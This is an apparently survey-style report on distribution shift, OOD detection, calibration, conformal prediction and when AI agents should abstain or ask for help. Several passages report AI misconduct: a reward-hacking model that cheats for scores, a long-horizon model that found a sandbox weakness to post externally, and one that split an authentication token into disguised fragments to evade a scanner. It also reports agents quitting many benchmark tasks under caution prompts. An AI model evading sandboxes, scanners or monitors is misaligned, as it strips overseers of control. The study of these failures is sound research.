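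Hacker-Opus differs from CoinRun because its training rewards were faulty and cheating earned them, so it is not strictly a case of goal misgeneralisation. Its willingness to do harmful things for a high score did generalise. Shah and colleagues had a similar difficulty classifying the behaviour of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Its training might have contained too few harmful questions to teach it to refuse. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the advice. Classifying such a failure requires knowing what the developers actually rewarded.

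Either a goal of scoring highly or a collection of habits that only graded tasks bring out would explain why Hacker-Opus misbehaved in some tests and not in others. OpenAI defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents whatever is grading it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, which leaves this question open. Such a model may value approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The two kinds of model could behave the same in every graded test and then differently once they could avoid modification by giving up a good score.

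The immediate problem for a developer is that Hacker-Opus is very hard to identify as misaligned from the usual tests of behaviour, as one of its creators points out. Those tests would reveal the misconduct only if they included both a score to be gained and a harmful way to gain it.

### From conversation to action

Companies have taught models much of their good conduct through conversations. Models with tools sometimes comply with requests they would refuse in chat, but training on conversations still helps agents somewhat.

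Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes three kinds of training material: high-quality conversations in which the model responds well to difficult questions, documents based on the written principles that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, and a varied set of environments. Each helped reduce misconduct in honeypot tests, which give the model a chance to misbehave and which Anthropic had kept out of training. So some good conduct carries over from conversation to other settings. Small changes in the form of the training data also mattered. Adding descriptions of tools improved the results, even if the model never used those tools in the example. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that most models had a weaker refusal signal when tools were available. A model that has only seen good conduct in plain conversations may partly associate it with the absence of tools.

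Training on conversations also leaves a gap. Anthropic (2026), which looked for misconduct in simulations with models from six developers, distinguishes harmful compliance, where a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where the model acts harmfully out of its own motivation. Learning to refuse requests mainly addresses harmful compliance. A model could learn to refuse every harmful request from a user and still have had little practice at restraint when the easiest way to fulfil a harmless request is harmful.

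### What long tasks revealed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff used it internally, with limited access and monitoring, and observed misconduct that the company's existing tests had not captured.

In one incident, during an internal evaluation, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which said to submit them on the public site GitHub. Its sandbox was supposed to block external access, but after an hour the model found a weakness and made the submission. Earlier models had given up on submitting.

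In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. The company's controls mostly checked individual actions, and each of these might have looked acceptable on its own.

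OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and it judged the missed cases to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

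Distribution shift is a natural explanation, since the earlier tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods. Shah and colleagues had shown in a simple game that running a system for longer can be a shift in itself. Their agent collected apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was a good policy. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

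OpenAI's account includes no comparison of this kind, so it doesn't establish shift as the cause. Longer tasks also give a model more chances to do something wrong. A model with a constant, independent 0.1% chance of an unwanted action at each step would take at least one such action in 2% of 20-step tasks and 86% of 2,000-step tasks, even though its behavior wouldn't change as the task went on. Greater ability is another possible cause, as earlier models failed to find weaknesses in the sandbox. The model also had two conflicting instructions in the contest.

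OpenAI emphasises persistence, but also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks. Training to address this kept the model aligned for longer, which suggests that forgetting was part of the problem. Forgetting can hardly explain the disguised token, since the model described the control it was evading. The developers may have reinforced persistence by rewarding the model for not giving up, with an unwanted side effect.

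Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the same model in the same tempting situation at the start of a task and again after many hours of work. If it misbehaved equally often at both points, the length of the task would matter mainly because longer tasks produce more such situations. If it misbehaved more often later, the long history in its input would be a likelier cause, and researchers could test whether shortening or summarising that history removed the effect.

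## Can a system tell when conditions are unfamiliar?

Developers can't test a system in every situation it will meet, so it would be useful if the system could detect unfamiliar conditions and then stop or signal for help. This involves at least four tasks. The table illustrates them with the road-scene classifier, whose accuracy fell from 92.5% to 80% in vans that work mostly after dark.

| Task | What it should establish | Example |
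|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Whether one input is unlike the training data | A horse-drawn carriage, if training included none |
| Shift detection | Whether a stream of inputs has changed | More night images than before |
| Accuracy estimation | How often the model is right, without labels | Accuracy has fallen to 80% |
| Calibrated confidence | How likely one prediction is to be right | "Pedestrian, 60%", where 60% of such predictions are right |

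A method that is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs may be useless for detecting a change in the stream of inputs, and vice versa. Every night image from the vans resembles night images from training, so an OOD detector should flag none of them, even though the stream has changed and accuracy has dropped. A single picture of a carriage is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show that the stream has changed. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* that it takes several samples to distinguish a shift from a rare event.

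### Noise and ignorance

A model can be uncertain because the input doesn't settle the answer (aleatoric uncertainty) or because its training didn't prepare it for the input (epistemic uncertainty). A blurred shape in the distance might be a pedestrian or a post, and no amount of training would settle which. A sharp photograph of a carriage is hard to identify only because the training data had no carriages, so adding some would help.

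One way to separate the two is an ensemble, a group of networks that developers train separately on the same data from different random starting values. Averaging their predictions gives

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Suppose two networks both give the blurred shape a 50% chance of being a pedestrian and 50% of being a post. The average prediction and each network's own prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. For the carriage, one network might be certain that it is a lorry and the other that it is a cyclist. The average is again 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so all the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

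Disagreement among networks is stronger evidence that an input is unfamiliar than agreement is that it is familiar. If every network has learned to recognise cows by the grass, they will all mistakenly detect a cow on an empty green hillside.

### Flagging a single input

Most OOD detectors take a model that already classifies inputs, compute a score from it, and flag an input if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score uses the model's own probabilities. A classifier computes a number z_k for each class, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

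p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and a low MSP counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The MSP depends only on the differences between logits. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives a picture a logit of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the MSP is 99.3%. It is also 99.3% if the logits are −3 and −8, although two such low logits might mean that the picture resembles neither animal. Some detectors therefore use the largest logit instead.

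Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The features are the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. For each class c, developers record the average features μ_c of the training examples, along with the covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input with features a to that class is

(a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

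If the features are uncorrelated, this means dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squaring it and adding up the squares. A difference of 2 from the average adds 4 to the total if the feature's standard deviation is 1, and 16 if it is 0.5. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that refining such scores won't fix them. A low MSP means that the model is unsure which of its known classes to choose, and a large distance means that an input's features are unusual. Neither means that the input came from a different distribution. An ambiguous picture from the training distribution can have a low MSP, and a classifier trained on cats and dogs can confidently label a picture of an aeroplane "cat" if it has the features the classifier uses to tell cats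 from dogs.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped.

Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. To estimate how well any feature-based detector could do, they trained a linear classifier on real examples of the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and even this could not clearly separate the harder ones from familiar inputs. Keeping only the most relevant features improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of OOD input made the detector worse at detecting others,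 so a developer would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like to choose the right features. Li and colleagues call the linear classifier's remaining errors irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

The argument matters more for some shifts than for others. If a detector misses a foggy picture of a dog that the model classifies correctly, no harm results. If it misses the aeroplane, the model will be wrong, because neither of its possible answers is right. The MSP is still of some use to a developer who mainly wants to catch mistakes among known classes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it often matches the best methods on benchmarks.

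Detectors also struggled with goal misgeneralisation. Plaut describes an experiment in CoinRun, the game in which an agent had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. Each detector decided when to hand control to a mentor, and the researchers compared it with handing over at random equally often. An ensemble did no better than random handovers, and neither did SVDD, which draws a boundary around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it. The highest probability the agent gave to any action was a better guide, though no method had more than moderate success. Plaut suspects that moving the coin, a small yellow object, is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually use to test detectors.

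### When is OOD detection learnable?

A detector normally has to learn from in-distribution examples alone, and these don't show which unfamiliar inputs it will meet. If some out-of-distribution inputs look exactly like familiar ones, no detector can flag them without also flagging familiar ones.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to study whether out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can be learned. In this theory, a task is learnable if some method will, with high probability, come close to the best possible result given enough examples. They find a condition that must hold for OOD detection to be learnable, and prove that OOD detection isn't learnable in several settings. They also note that some of the assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

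Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the standard. Uniform learnability requires one number of training examples that is enough for every case under consideration, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, and the researchers give algorithms for the learnable cases. These results are less useful to a developer who doesn't know which case applies and therefore can't tell how many examples are enough.

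### Base rates

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct.

AUC doesn't depend on how common out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are, so it doesn't show what share of a detector's alarms will be false. If about 1 in 1,000 inputs is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of them can flag only about 0.1% of ordinary inputs if half its alarms are to be right.

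Many of the correct alarms may also be unnecessary, since a system can often handle an unfamiliar input. *Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) compares such detectors to overcautious medical monitors, which endanger patients because staff respond less to constant alarms. The paper proposes monitoring whether the system is about to become unsafe, rather than whether its inputs have changed. Still, a detector whose alarms are correct only 2% of the time can be acceptable if checking an alarm takes little effort and missing an unfamiliar input could kill someone.

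### Detecting a change in a stream

A monitor that watches a stream can combine weak evidence from many inputs. Luo and colleagues train a network to look at two samples and guess which is more recent. If nothing has changed, no network can do better than chance at this. After n guesses, of which S_n were right, the monitor computes

M_n = e^(S_n) / (0.5 + 0.5e)^n

Each right guess multiplies M by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. These average to 1, so if there is no shift, M is a martingale, which means it behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so a monitor that raises the alarm at M = 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs. Thirteen right guesses in a row are enough to take M from 1 to 100.

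The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed shifts, and no test can be guaranteed to detect an arbitrarily small shift quickly. The guarantee also assumes that, without a shift, the order of the samples carries no information. Images recorded from morning to night violate this assumption, so the method treats a whole run of a task as one sample.

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) use several such monitors to find the cause of a shift. They simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. A failing camera makes the images grainy but shouldn't change how far the aircraft strays from the line, whereas a new airport changes both. An alarm on the inputs alone therefore suggests replacing the camera, while alarms on both inputs and outputs suggest collecting new training data. This diagnosis assumes that grainy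 images don't distort the model's estimates much. The monitors took 14.9 samples on average to detect camera noise and 21.7 to detect a new airport, compared with 38.1 and 62.8 for an earlier method. They raised no false alarms in 100 runs.

These monitors would also raise an alarm in the school buses, where the shift towards daytime driving makes the road-scene classifier more accurate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose an alarm that responds only to a rise in risk. It compares an upper bound U on the risk in the original conditions with a lower bound L_t on the risk in deployment, which it updates as correct answers arrive. The alarm sounds when

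L_t > U + tolerance

Suppose the classifier's error rate on the test set was 7.5%, with an upper bound of 8%, and the operators will accept an increase of 5 points. The alarm then sounds once they can be confident that the error rate in the vans is above 13%.

The lower bound must stay valid however often the operators check it. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on new data every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, even if the deployment distribution keeps changing.

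The method needs some correct answers from deployment, which may arrive too late to be useful. Luo and colleagues also object that performance may stay steady until it suddenly collapses, as when a bolt slowly loosens and then falls out. A monitor on the inputs might detect the change while there is still time to act, but it would also raise more alarms about harmless changes.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predictions with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other level of confidence. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort N predictions into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

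ECE = the sum over groups of (number in group / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images. On 600 of them its confidence is 95% and it is right 90% of the time. On the other 400 its confidence is 70% and it is right 60% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. This model is 78% accurate overall, so if it assigned 78% confidence to every image, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell the easier images from the harder ones.

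Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how calibration changes under shift. They applied 16 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity and compared several ways of estimating confidence, including temperature scaling, dropout and an ensemble of ten networks. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, which developers choose using held-out data from the training distribution. With logits of 2 and 0, for example, a T of 2 lowers the confidence from 88% to 73%. Dropout averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. The table shows the ECE across the 80 corrupted versions of the test set.

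| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration got worse as the corruption became more severe, whichever method the researchers used. Good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over to corrupted data. Temperature scaling is limited for this reason, since its constant corrects the overconfidence the model shows on the training distribution, and the model may be far more overconfident elsewhere.

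Ensembles did best on most tests. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its calibration under strong shift, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from having more parameters. About five networks provided most of the benefit, but running five takes about five times as much computation as running one.

The ranking of methods varied by dataset. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that was hard to use on larger networks did best. On advertising data, where the researchers simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the categories, the ensemble's median ECE (0.100) was no better than the ordinary network's (0.097), and temperature scaling made calibration worse. On DNA sequences that included unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

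### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers can estimate a calibrated model's accuracy without labels, because its average confidence equals its accuracy. For any model, the difference between the two is at most the expected calibration error (ECE), so if the ECE in deployment is 0.03, average confidence is within 3 percentage points of accuracy. However, developers can't measure the ECE in deployment without labels, and the results from Ovadia and colleagues suggest that it will be higher than in testing.

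*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, discussed at the start, uses a confidence threshold instead. Suppose a model is 92.5% accurate on held-out data, and 92.5% of its predictions there have a confidence above 0.62. If only 82% of its predictions in deployment are above 0.62, the method estimates an accuracy of 82%. The model doesn't need to be calibrated, but the share of predictions above the threshold must still match the accuracy after the shift.

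### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model, including a badly calibrated one.

Developers take n labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on, and give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. They sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the threshold q. With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every answer y with

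1 − p(y | x) ≤ q

If q is 0.8, the set contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 20%. If the model assigns an image probabilities of 55% for a pedestrian, 30% for a post and 15% for a cyclist, the set is {pedestrian, post}.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer.

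This 90% is an average over the whole distribution. In the road-scene classifier, the sets might contain the right answer for 95% of daytime images and only 45% of night images. With 90% daytime images, coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as guaranteed. In the delivery vans, where 60% of the images show night scenes, coverage falls to 65%. The counting argument no longer applies because night images tend to have high scores, so a new example from the vans is more likely to rank near the top.

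Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this with importance weights. When the developers choose q for the vans, they weight the labelled examples so that night images count for more. This restores 90% coverage on average if the shift is a covariate shift and the weights are right. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention similar corrections for label shift.

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shift, but needs to learn the right answer after each prediction. It adjusts the target miss rate a_t at every step:

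a_(t+1) = a_t + γ × (0.10 − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast the target adjusts. If γ is 0.05, a miss lowers the target by 0.045, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.005. One miss in every ten predictions keeps the target steady. If misses become more common than that, the target falls until the sets include every possible answer, so the misses can't continue indefinitely. With these settings and a starting target of 0.10, the average miss rate over 1,000 predictions must be within 2 percentage points of 10%, however the data change.

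However, this average doesn't show when the misses occur, and they could all come in the first minutes after dark. Adaptive conformal prediction suits tasks where the correct answer is known soon after the prediction, such as predicting where a nearby car will be in two seconds. Lin and Lee describe a monitor that uses it to predict safety violations by simulated self-driving vehicles. The monitor caught most violations in time, even under shift, but it needed faster computation to run in real time.

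### Confidence in language models

A language model can express confidence in at least two ways. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and it can also write a statement such as "I am 90% sure".

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability each model computed for the letter it chose. Most models were overconfident, often giving a probability above 95% when they were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07).

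The probabilities were still informative. If a model assigns 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, but its probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The AUC measures this separation. The table gives results for some of the 14 models that Plaut and colleagues tested in an earlier version of the study.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
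| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

More accurate models generally had a higher AUC, with a correlation of 0.83, and Plaut and colleagues expect this trend to continue as models improve. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a higher AUC, though. Mixtral was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

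Base models, which have had pretraining but no chat training, are much better calibrated. Plaut concludes that later training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the finding to open-ended questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. The researchers sample several answers and group them by meaning. If 8 out of 10 samples name the same city in different words, the model's confidence in that city is 80%. Base models were well calibrated by this measure. According to the paper's theory, this calibration should arise when a model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed across meanings.

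Many companies don't release their models' computed probabilities, so tests of current models often rely on stated confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. On questions where the evidence was buried, it gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, and about 22 of those were wrong. Only 4 wrong answers had lower confidence, so a rule that sent every answer below 90% to a person would have missed most of the errors. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

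*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) tested 12 models on chemistry questions. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and average confidence were both 83.8%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.027. Many others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average confidence of 99% or 100% but an accuracy between 56% and 72%. Qwen3-8B, a small model trained for the study to be better calibrated, had an average confidence only 3.6 points below its accuracy. The gap was small because overconfidence on some questions offset underconfidence on others, and the model's ECE was still 0.141.

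Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst in the study. In every family, larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. This may be partly because they know more, since the Brier score also improves with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24. The contrast between Gemini's results on the two tests suggests that developers can't assume good calibration on one set of questions will carry over to another.

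Unsolved problems are among the least familiar inputs a model can receive. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it judged it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates roughly predicted which conjectures it would settle (AUC 0.714). The conjectures may have been harder to rank because the selection excluded those the model judged least promising.

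## What should a system do when it is uncertain?

Whether a system should act on an uncertain prediction depends on how likely the prediction is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose that acting gains g if the prediction is right and loses L if it is wrong, while doing nothing has a value of zero. If p is the probability of being right, the expected value of acting is

p × g − (1 − p) × L

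This is above zero only if

p > L / (L + g)

If a right action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the system should act only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Distribution shift can make this rule fail without warning. Suppose a system is 95% confident in its predictions. If it is calibrated, acting on them gains 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 80% but leaves its confidence at 95%, the system will keep acting and lose 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 on average. Raising the threshold to 0.94 would not help, because the system's confidence would still be above it.

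In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, about 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 118 confident answers to questions with buried evidence were wrong. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and abstaining scores zero, those 118 answers would have scored about 96 − 198 = −102, so the model would have done better to abstain on all of them.

### Alternatives to acting

A system that doesn't act on its prediction has at least four other options.

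| Response | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Doing nothing must be harmless | Stopping is dangerous, as in the middle of surgery |
| Fall back on a safe default | A simpler action that is known to be safe | The new conditions make the default unsafe too |
| Gather information | Time and a safe way to look | The information doesn't exist, or looking does damage |
| Ask a person | Someone who knows the answer and can respond in time | The decision is urgent, or there are too many requests |

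The threshold above applies only when doing nothing causes no loss. If doing nothing causes a loss of c, the threshold falls to (L − c) / (L + g). A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and if that risk is equivalent to a loss of 2, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Lin and Lee object to abstention partly for this reason, since it leaves a system inactive when nobody is there to take over. They propose recovery instead, in which a program alters unfamiliar inputs to make them more like the training data. For example, it might remove noise from a photograph or adjust its contrast before passing it to the classifier. This restored some of the lost accuracy in their tests on image classifiers. But altering the input does not help when the uncertainty is about what the system is allowed to do, such as whether a robot may break a vase.

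Asking a person can be worthwhile even when the system is fairly sure. If the person is always right and each request costs k, asking is worth g − k, and the system should act alone only if

p > 1 − k / (L + g)

With a gain of 1, a loss of 9 and a penalty of 0.2 per request, this threshold is 0.98, so a system that is 95% sure should still ask.

The work of answering requests grows quickly when one person supervises many systems. Suppose 200 agents each make 100 decisions an hour and ask for help with 1% of them. If each answer takes two minutes, the 200 requests an hour will occupy about seven people. If a software update then confuses all the agents at once and they ask for help with 10% of decisions, answering them will take about 67 people. Plaut accepts that asking may become impractical at some ratio of agents to supervisors. He argues that in high-stakes uses, developers shouldn't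 deploy agents they can't at least partly supervise, but he expects commercial pressure to lead some developers to do so anyway.

A system with a wrong goal might also avoid asking for help, or misreport how uncertain it is. Plaut concedes this, and intends asking for help to be part of training rather than a way to catch a system that is already misaligned. If training leaves the system unsure of its objective, it has a reason to ask, because it can learn more about that objective from the answer.

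### Asking for help in CoinRun

CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run right instead of getting the coin, can also test whether an agent asks for help at the right moment. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action, and then the first agent resumed control.

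The agent collected more coins with each of the five tested measures of uncertainty about its next action than it did without help. But it mostly asked for help after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came across the coin. Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, worked significantly better, probably because it brought in the mentor earlier.

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the altered levels themselves to decide when to ask. Developers couldn't normally do this, since it requires access to the deployment distribution. The first program received the screen image as input, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second received only the agent's internal features, and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned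 to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Both programs did far better than the other methods, but the second one's behaviour suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. The coin's position had never mattered in training, so the agent had no need to track it. A detector that relies on those features can't flag a misplaced coin, even if it measures distance well.

In the later CoinRun experiment that Plaut describes, by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), the mentor kept control for the rest of the level after the agent's first request. The agent's highest action probability had beaten the standard detectors, and the only simple method with comparable results was deciding at random at each step whether to ask. This random method also did better than choosing whole levels at random to hand over.

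The random rule works because a level ends when the agent gets the coin. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, the agent has an 18% chance of asking within 20 steps and an 87% chance within 200. It therefore mostly hands over long levels, where it has missed the coin. Asking for help when uncertain about the next action may also have worked better than in 2024 because a late request now brought enough help to go back for the coin.

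Late requests are good enough only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. Plaut points out that the random rule would not protect against an agent whose wrong goal is harmful, and suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. Until someone runs such a test, the success of the simple rules is little evidence that they would prevent irreversible mistakes.

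### Letting language models quit

ToolEmu is a benchmark of 144 tasks for language model agents, in which another language model simulates the tools. The user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. For example, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent that picks the first one may lose the money permanently.

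In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with three sets of instructions. The first was the benchmark's usual prompt. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its possible actions, or if it lacked the information or knowledge to act safely, but not if it could first learn more by safe means. A colleague who knew nothing about the benchmark wrote this version, which reduces the risk that the wording was fitted to the test.

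A language model, Qwen3-32B, rated safety and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised average safety by 0.17 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.01. The detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table compares the usual prompt with the detailed instructions for some of the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
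|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 2% |

The overall averages combine two groups of models with different results. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open ones gained only 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that helpfulness fell so little because agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway. That is plausible for a benchmark designed around ambiguous requests, but it leaves open how often the same instructions would make an agent quit a clear task.

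The study also lacks a baseline prompt that urges the agent to be safe without mentioning quitting, so the researchers can't tell whether quitting improved safety or the warning simply made the agents more careful. Plaut, who supervised the study, says they plan to add this baseline.

Quitting doesn't seem to explain all of the gains in the published safety scores. Llama 3.3 70B quit 3 of the 144 tasks. Even if the safety score on each of those had risen from 0 to 3, the average would have risen by only 0.06, but it rose by 0.12. GPT-5 quit 17 tasks, and each would have had to gain about 2.8 points to account for its whole improvement. Some of these gains may be chance variation, since Llama's safety score also rose by 0.10 under the simpler instructions, when it never quit. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 104 tasks, which could easily account for its whole gain.

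### Why models guess

Bonagiri and colleagues describe the agents' reluctance to quit as a "compulsion to act". Language models show a similar tendency when they answer questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written prompt helped, as it did in ToolEmu, but the researchers concluded that it did not fix the models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

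*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets L to zero in the decision rule, so the threshold is also zero and a model should always guess. Even a blind guess on a question with four options scores 0.25 on average. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

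They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, as in the example at the start of this section. A model then does best by answering only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

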